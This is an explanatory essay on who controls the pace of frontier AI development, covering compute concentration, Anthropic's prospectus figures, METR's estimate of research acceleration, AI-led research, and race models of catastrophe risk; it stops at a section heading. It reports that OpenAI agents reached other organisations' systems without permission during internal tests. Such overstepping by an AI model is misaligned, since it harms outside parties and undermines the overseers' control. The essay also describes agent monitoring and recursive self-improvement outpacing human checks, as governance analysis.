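# Who sets the pace of frontier AI when governments are weak and private firms dominate development

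## Frontier AI, state capacity and the meaning of pace

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building its successors. "General-purpose" means that one model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a computer, whereas older systems each did a single task. The companies that train such models are called frontier developers, and in late 2026 the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) writes that a small number of private companies now decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release it.

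Kim (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum* that the US government laid the foundations of the internet, an earlier technology of similar reach. A defence agency set the research agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols, and universities did much of the building with public money. When private firms arrived in large numbers in the 1990s, they worked within a framework that the state had designed. Large language models have no such public foundation. Their commercial promise was visible early, the data and talent were already in private hands, and firms built the foundations before most governments had asked how to govern the technology.

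### How few companies do the building

Industry made 87 of the 95 "notable" AI models listed for 2025, or 91.6%, and universities working alone made one, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). The annual count uses models that the research group Epoch AI selects by hand for technical advance, historical significance or citations. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and China's Alibaba 11. By country, the United States had 50 and China 30. The list does not include every model, and the number of models a company releases is a poor guide to its place at the frontier. Anthropic, for example, has only seven.

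Computing power is a better guide, because training and running a frontier model takes huge numbers of specialised chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines frontier developers as the organisations at the cutting edge of capability, whether they have the most chips or, like the leading Chinese labs, stay competitive with fewer. The estimates so far cover five American developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same peak output.

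| Developer | Computing power in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI estimated these figures from power capacity, spending and press reports. The intervals for the top two companies overlap so much that either may have led.

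Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably use under half of the world's AI chips, with the rest going to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video models and other uses. The medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents. That is 38% of the 16 million that Epoch AI took to be running worldwide, or about half if chips need six months to get from sale to operation instead of three. Epoch AI expects the share of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic above all, to grow.

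OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use from cloud companies. By Epoch AI's count, five firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Because so few companies own or make the chips, a government that wanted to control frontier AI could start with those companies instead of the developers.

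However, the developers' lead over everyone else is short. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Research pace, release pace and adoption pace

"The pace of AI" may refer to any of three speeds. Research pace is how fast capabilities improve inside the companies. Release pace is how fast new models reach customers, and adoption pace is how fast society starts using them.

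Events at OpenAI in 2026 show that the pace of research and the pace of release can diverge. Between May and July, OpenAI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) reached other organisations' systems without permission while under evaluation. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the company then paused parts of its frontier-model development, a decision about the pace of research. Within weeks of the pause, in early September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers, a model with major gains in science, coding and cybersecurity.

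OpenAI's leaders made both decisions, but outsiders can influence them in very different ways. Customers notice a release, and a regulator can at least see it. Research happens inside the company, and its speed is set by the managers who allocate chips and staff and by the suppliers of those chips. A rule about releases would have done little to prevent the summer's incident, because the agents were running in the company's internal tests.

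Users and institutions, rather than developers, largely set the pace of adoption. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, UN News (2026) reported in July, and no developer can order them to start or stop. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that any organisation deploying AI can bring it into real decisions only as fast as it can defend those decisions afterwards. A hospital must answer to its patients, for example, and a bank to its regulator. Governments are also large buyers and can set conditions for the systems they let into public services. Adoption is probably the pace they can influence most directly, but it matters least to people who fear what happens inside the laboratories.

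"Pacing", a common word since the summer, concerns research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses it to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and let outsiders confirm this, without halting training.

### State capacity: information, authority, enforcement

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. With frontier AI, this requires information about what the companies are doing, the legal authority to make rules for them, and the means to enforce those rules.

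Information about frontier AI is scarce outside the companies that build it. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than regulators do, so sudden advances may catch governments unprepared. One reason is the gap in funding. Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. The companies have also been publishing less. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, developers released 80 without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. Many safety assessments come from the developers, according to *AI explained*, UN India's summary of findings by a scientific panel that the United Nations set up. The panel's experts describe an "evidence dilemma" in which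 policymakers need reliable data before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time enough data exists.

Kim adds that the companies do not fully understand their models either; they enlarge them, see what emerges and adjust. Even with full access to a laboratory, a government would therefore have an incomplete picture. As a solution, Kim points to the precedent of genetically modified crops. In the 1990s governments set the conditions under which a modified organism could enter the food system, and decided who had to demonstrate that it was safe, without trying to match the biotechnology firms in research. Such a rule makes the company do the work of establishing whether its product is safe. But it applies when a product leaves the laboratory, so it affects release and adoption and would not cover an accident in internal testing.

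*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of how the state of North Carolina governs AI, compares what the executive can do alone with what requires a statute. The executive can order agencies to list the AI systems they use and can set up oversight teams, but public enforcement and a right for citizens to sue require the state legislature. An inventory also fits into an existing office's reporting routine, while a complaint process with real powers needs new staff and legal standing. One official told the researchers that the people meant to carry out the commitments were overwhelmed. The study concerns a government's own use of AI, which is far easier to oversee than OpenAI, and even there the state began by making its AI use visible and does not yet have enforcement in place.

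Chesterman stresses that states still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the military was using the company's model in operations in Iran. A government can be strong enough to punish a developer and still have no settled way of learning what the developer is training or deciding whether the training should continue. Segal took the episode to show that there is no predictable balance of power between the companies and the American state.

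### Political fragmentation

A government may have all three parts of state capacity and still fail to act because different bodies hold them. This is called political fragmentation, where authority is divided so that no one can decide for all of them.

Some of it lies between branches and agencies of one government. In North Carolina, legislators have neither passed nor voted down the bills with enforcement provisions that are sitting in committee, including Senate Bill 735.

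A second division runs between levels of government. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) reports that by July 2025 all 50 American states had introduced AI legislation and 38 had adopted a total of around 100 measures. The Trump administration proposed a ten-year moratorium on such state rules and threatened to withhold federal money from states that defied it, but Congress rejected the proposal. *Regulating AI* (2026) describes the resulting situation as volatile and lacking a coherent national framework. Because the White House could not override the states without Congress, the two kinds of division compounded each other.

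The gaps are wider between countries. In 2024 the United Nations reviewed the seven most important international initiatives on AI and found that only seven states, the members of the G7, were party to all of them, while 100 states were party to none. Chesterman, who cites the count, also notes that companies tend to look for permissive jurisdictions, so a strict rule in one country may move the work to another.

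### Accountability, and who can say no

If a few companies set the pace of frontier AI, are they accountable to everyone else? Accountability requires both answerability, which is a duty to explain and justify one's actions, and the possibility of a consequence if the explanation is not good enough. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this distinction from the theory of public accountability and apply it to the decisions of AI laboratories. A company that publishes a candid record of a risky decision has answered for it, but it is accountable only if the record can lead to a correction, a repair, a change in the institution or, in serious cases, a sanction. They call the responsible manager's name on the record "decoration" if no such consequence is possible.

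Their analysis of control separates the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, which people often conflate. Companies build the systems and also make the decisions. Independent evaluators can examine the systems and give warnings but cannot stop anything. Governments can regulate, but only within their borders. Investors could put a price on the risk but more often reward speed. No structure connects these groups. Full control would require someone who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action in time to make a difference, and who is accountable for failing to do so.

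They propose that everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier AI should answer three questions in public.

1. Which person within the organisation has the power to refuse, and who is answerable if the work goes ahead?
2. Which outsiders review that decision, and what powers do they have if they object to it?
3. What follows once AI systems produce their own successors more quickly than people can examine them?

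The first question is about the power to stop a training run or a deployment outright, not just recommend a delay. On the second, Rosenbacke and colleagues think most laboratories would have to admit that an outsider can only ask, warn or publish. The third is about time. OpenAI engineers saw early signs of the summer's trouble in May but understood them only after an audit in July, so even people with full access were about two months behind.

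The proposal also sets a standard for replies, to keep public-relations departments from writing them. An answer should contain a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has. The standard is useful but has limits, which its writers mostly concede. It does not settle how fast is too fast, and it assumes that engineers can technically halt a system once someone with authority tells them to. There is also no evidence yet that answering the questions changes what a laboratory does. Three of the four people behind the proposal disclose that they also work on tools for the kind of decision review it recommends.

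### The year 2026 in order

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon lasted from late 2025 into early 2026, and OpenAI's incident ran from May to July. Also in July, the UN's scientific panel on AI issued its preliminary report, and the Secretary-General told governments not to wait. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A day later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). GPT-6 Astra followed in early September. On 3 September the sponsors of three state laws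 on frontier AI called the summer's events a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Amodei's essay on pacing appeared within days, and Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said they supported its direction. On 21 September the UN panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable systems. Eight days later six American companies signed a White House accord on AI safety, which *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes as a set of voluntary commitments. President Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

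## What drives the speed: computing power, money and AI that does AI research

A developer needs computing power to train a frontier model, and money to buy it. Its managers divide this computing power between serving customers and building the next model, and once that model works, researchers use it to build the one after. Investors, suppliers, managers and a few public bodies each control part of this cycle. The cycle is easiest to follow at Anthropic, because in October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the prospectus an American company publishes before first selling shares to the public.

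### Capital, chips and electricity

The money comes from investors and customers. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the amount Anthropic has raised at $141 billion and the amount it has on hand at $131 billion. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times that of a year earlier, and about $17 billion in the third quarter alone. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes a feedback loop in which revenue pays for more computing power. Todd found that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025.

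Chips take a long time to arrive. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It probably ordered chips in 2025 for this autumn's training runs, before it could know how good the models would be.

Suppliers of computing power also affect the pace. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*, Anthropic told investors in a draft prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly see it as a competitor and have been unwilling to supply all the capacity it needs. It has had to make other arrangements, which raise its costs.

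Data centres also need a connection to the electricity grid, and grid access and chip export controls are among the few points in the cycle where governments already make decisions. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The commission wants to settle who gets connected and who pays, but it has no mandate over what AI models can do.

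The supply of chips may eventually slow every developer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The leading developers have expanded faster than the world's chip supply by taking a growing share of it. Once they use most of the chips, they can expand only as fast as that supply grows. That could happen within a few years, and research might then slow without anyone choosing to slow it.

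### How a company divides its computing power

| Anthropic | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure, all uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

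Tom's Hardware drew these figures from the prospectus and estimated the last two rows. Claude is Anthropic's family of models. The share of computing costs that went to training, research and internal use rose from about half to about two thirds in a year. Over the same period, customers wanted more computing power than Anthropic had, so the company was giving up sales to build better models sooner.

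Anthropic treats its chips as one pool for all purposes and does not disclose how it divides them among those purposes. A manager can move chips from one use to another without anyone outside the company noticing, and no law requires the company to get permission.

Safety research gets a small share of computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how the company used its chips in one week of July 2026. Safety received about 6% of the computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the portion that AI agents used for their own research, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If that week was typical, safety research took roughly 4% of all Anthropic's computing power. The company considers the figures conservative because it counted work as capability research when it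 served safety and capability equally, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. Some safety research also needs people more than chips. At OpenAI, documented staff time for safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, according to the company's *Research acceleration*.

The most direct way to control the pace of research is to change how a company divides its chips. A company that moved a tenth of its chips from capability research to safety would slow down without breaking a contract or delaying a product it had already built.

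### Long contracts and public shareholders

In an amended filing on 2 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its contracts include $114.5 billion with Google Cloud until 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon until 2036, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*. Some of the money depends on conditions such as how much capacity the suppliers deliver, but much of it does not. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had to pay about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion whether or not it used the chips.

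Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue comes to about $68 billion a year, so the company will need much higher sales to cover the costs it has committed to.

If a company paused training, it could use the chips to serve customers it now turns away. But after a long slowdown, rivals would have better models and customers could leave, while the company's bills would stay the same. Anthropic tells investors that new models drive usage and revenue, and that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. A delay of a few weeks would cost little compared with a long slowdown. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing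 reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic did delay training a powerful model over security concerns.

Anthropic has little profit to absorb a fall in sales. It had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 and $567 million in the third quarter, while quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. The much larger net loss for the first half, $80.7 billion, came mostly from accounting rules, because notes that investors can convert into shares rose in value along with the company.

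Public shareholders will not be able to outvote the founders, who hold 50.1% of the votes through a special share, but they can add pressure by selling. A lower share price would make it more expensive for the company to raise the hundreds of billions of dollars it needs, and would reduce the value of shares held by staff. The founders could still choose to slow down, but the share price would reflect investors' reaction every day.

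### METR's estimate of the acceleration

The best outside estimate of how fast a developer's models are improving is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use.

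METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, where success is easy to check, about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The calculation uses an index that combines many benchmark results into one score, which puts old and new models on the same scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of the models behind the estimate are internal ones that Anthropic finished training between July and October and had not released. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, which did not include these newest models.

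Other reasonable choices of data and method give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. To explain this gap, METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that the company may tune its models less to benchmarks than others do. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warns that the period before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. An acceleration is likely on nearly all of these readings, but the factor of two is much less certain.

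METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, though it calls this number very uncertain too. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up. METR had internal data that the economists lacked, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

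Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. In informal polls, users of its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because people answered quickly and because one person's speed is different from a company's.

A standard formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how both numbers could be right. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole goes faster by

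1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

With *s* = 12, the work as a whole goes twice as fast when *p* is about 55%. Even if AI then did its 55% instantly, the overall speedup would rise only to 2.2 times. Any further speedup has to come from the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to run or deciding which ones are worth running. METR did not calculate the speedup this way, but the illustration shows why the remaining bottlenecks matter so much. METR saw none that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about them several times during the assessment and is not confident.

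### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index grades research tasks from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where AI works entirely alone. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but none of the work had reached AL5.

To build the index, the company sorted about 15,000 tasks from internal records into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A model's grades for its own family's contribution are weak evidence. The index's rise over six months is probably more reliable than its level, if the grading method stayed the same.

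OpenAI uses a simpler measure, the share of tasks that agents finish on their own. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates that this share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35% of those that involved launching one. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for each day that its human researchers work.

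Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* distinguishes choosing which experiment to run from carrying it out, and people still do most of the choosing. On a standard test of carrying out experiments, Claude speeds up the code that trains a small model. The best Claude model made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025 and about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

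To test judgment, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models for a better next step. A Claude judge with access to the session's outcome rated the model's suggestion better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model of the previous November. Because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher was wrong, the result shows that models improved but doesn't show that they have better judgment than researchers.

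Naam thinks benchmarks overstate what the models can do. Naam estimates that, at an 80% success rate, agents can handle real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while forecasts based on benchmarks imply tasks more than 30 times as long. This is a strong objection to predictions that AI will soon replace researchers. It is a weaker objection to the claim that research has already sped up, because an assistant that often fails can still save time when a person checks its work.

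### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. Anthropic's strict definition is an AI that designs and develops its own successor without people. No company has built one. Amodei uses the term more loosely for what is already happening, and gives it as the first of his two reasons for slowing down.

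In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains why the process could keep accelerating. If a new model takes over much of the coding and experimentation, its successor arrives sooner and takes over more. Suppose one generation takes six months and each later one takes a fifth less time than the one before. The following rounds would take 4.8 months, then 3.8, then 3.1, and any number of generations would fit into 30 months. In practice, limits on chips, electricity and training time would stop the series early. But even a few rounds would leave people less time to check each model before it starts work on the next.

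Researchers disagree about how far this acceleration will go. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Anthropic describes a future, which it thinks unlikely, in which progress levels off because judgment does not improve with scale or because chips and electricity run short. The disagreement is mainly about whether AI can take over the choice of research directions, and there is still little evidence on this.

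Whatever the answer, some decisions about the pace of research can shift to managers inside a company. Anthropic's researchers work with models that customers do not have, so a model begins to affect the pace of research as soon as managers give it to staff. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's main internal platform. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week. Managers chose how many agents to run, what the agents could access and how closely to monitor them. They made those choices before any release, so rules about releases did not cover them.

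Anthropic also judges for itself whether AI has doubled its earlier rate of progress, a threshold in its safety policy that calls for stronger security and monitoring. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two and it thought a higher figure plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models.

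Investors also have a stake in this process. In Zvi's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the company's business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI build its successors, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. Amodei has asked the industry to pursue recursive self-improvement very carefully, if at all.

### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that the speed of laboratories matters less than most of this suggests. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing new methods from developing products, and both from the slow process in which people and institutions change their work to use them. In one of their examples, factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until owners redesigned the buildings and the work, which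 took decades. In a guide to the essay later that year, they argued that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, which gives governments many chances to step in after a model leaves the laboratory.

The adoption figures for 2026 fit this account only in part, because AI is spreading far faster than electricity did in factories. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 each in the year to September, up from about 950 a year before. Existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. According to Anthropic, the share of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, where coding agents are visibly at work has more than doubled since late 2025. Epoch AI reported in October that near-daily use of AI had also more than doubled.

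However, these figures mostly measure spending and use, while Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is about how institutions reorganise. Much of Anthropic's growth comes from software developers, who, unlike hospitals, can test an agent's work in minutes and use it without a regulator's approval. Anthropic also writes that today's models are at an early stage of spreading through the economy. Adoption has been fast where mistakes are easy to find, but as of 2026 the argument has not yet been tested in the fields where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays.

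The argument is weakest for the laboratories. AI companies adopt AI faster than anyone else because they build the tools, employ people who know how to use them and face few outside rules about internal work. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. Slow adoption by hospitals and schools does not delay this. OpenAI's agents also broke into other organisations' systems during internal tests last summer, so a model can do harm without being deployed to customers.

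Slow adoption could still slow AI research by limiting developers' revenue. Anthropic has ordered chips on the assumption that its sales will keep growing quickly, and its revenue must rise by about half from its third-quarter pace just to match the yearly cost of its five largest deals. If other industries took decades to adopt AI, as factories did with electricity, developers could not pay for the computing power they have already promised to buy.

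## Why no company slows down alone

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange, in which each company would rather slow down, but only if its rivals do too.

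Economists use game theory to study such situations, in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing course alone, but it can still be bad for everyone. If every company races because the others do, they may all prefer a slower race, yet none may have a reason to slow down first.

### Cutting safety to win

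*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

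A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has only made a disaster more likely. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss, or *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

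*s* = *µ* / (*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

With *µ* = 1 and two bitter rivals (*e* = 1), each team chooses a safety level of *s* = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the probability is 80%. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five. A higher *µ* also lowers the risk, because skill matters more and a team gains less by skimping on safety.

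In this model, disaster is more likely when teams know their capabilities. If the two bitter rivals each learn their own capability, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, and it stays at 67% if they also learn each other's. A team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risk, while a team without any of this information chooses a moderate level of safety.

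Having more teams usually adds to the danger too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams gamble then, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

### A prize for one and a danger for all

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the pace of an AI race, which Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out because it does not include time. Gan follows three companies through a "takeoff period" that begins with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research gets 5%, and the company decides how to split the rest between the other two. Each company's total computing power doubles every six months.

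In any month, danger comes from using the current model and from training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. Both dangers shrink as safety knowledge builds up. A company that slows down spends more months exposed to danger, but it knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability. With Gan's numbers, the extra knowledge reduces the danger by more than the extra months add to it.

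A catastrophe at any of the three companies destroys the future value of all of them. If there is no catastrophe, one company wins a commercial prize, and companies that arrive earlier have better odds of winning it. A one-month head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year head start by 2.5.

Gan then works out how much safety a month of delay must buy before a company accepts it. The company's speed endangers all three, but the company counts only its own loss. It also gives up a month of discounted profit and some of its chance at the prize. It accepts the delay only if this lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by at least

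*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), *κ* is how sensitive the prize is to arrival dates (0.075), and *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake (one half). For three companies, the two terms are 0.75% and 7.5%, which add up to about 8.3%.

A common rule that limits every company at once changes this calculation. If all three slow down equally, none loses ground to the others, and the calculation includes everyone's losses. A month of delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by 0.25%, which is 33 times less than the reduction needed when one company slows down alone.

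| Gan's scenarios | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three companies, prize does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
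| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule almost stops capability research, because smaller cuts gain so little time. With Gan's numbers, a company that devotes a share *x* of its computing power to research finishes after *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

At *x* = 0.5 this gives 18 months. If the company halves its research share to 0.25, the square root is 1.414 and the last bracket is 1.828. Their product is 2.586, so the right-hand side is 3.586, which is 2 to the power 1.842. *T* is therefore 12 × 1.842, or 22.1 months. Halving the research share delays arrival by only about four months.

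There are two reasons for this. Research has diminishing returns, so half the computing power still gives about 71% of the pace. Companies also keep getting more chips, so a slower company has more of them when it reaches each later stage. By the same formula, a company that cut research from 50% to 40% of its chips would finish little more than a month later. Under the common rule, a company's total computing power doubles more than eleven times in 69 months, so 0.06% of the final total exceeds everything it had at the start.

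### Restraint by one company, audits and open publication

Suppose only one of the three companies adopts the common rule's research share. Gan finds that its rivals then slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Gan's formulas also imply that the company would finish about four years after its rivals, and that its chance of the prize would fall from one in three to about 1%.

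A short pause sets a company back much less than a long one. A one-month delay lowers a company's odds against each rival by about 7%, which may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted brief delays but not long ones. In the model, a voluntary promise by all three companies would not hold, because each could gain by speeding up again while the others kept their word.

The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan models the accord's possible effect as an increase in safety research. If every company raised safety from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the racing companies would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on research, the probability would be 4.1%.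 Each company would therefore still have its reasons to race under audits, although the 21-point reduction would be well worth having.

Gan's model probably exaggerates how much the companies would speed up, because it leaves out revenue from customers. A company that puts 25% of its computing power into safety and 75% into research has none left to serve customers. This carries no penalty in the model, but real developers need the revenue to pay for their chips. The model also does not measure how well audits work.

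Open publication would slow the race, at least in an ideal form where every company publishes its capability findings immediately. All companies would then work from the same frontier, and none could get ahead. Each company's research would also advance everyone's models, so the company would bear the full danger its research creates. Gan shows that companies would then voluntarily do the same total amount of research as they would under a common rule.

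In practice, companies usually publish late and keep some research private, and both bring back part of the contest. Open-weight releases are even further from the ideal of full, immediate publication, because developers often release the weights without the code or methods that produced them. Publication also helps foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### What Gan assumed

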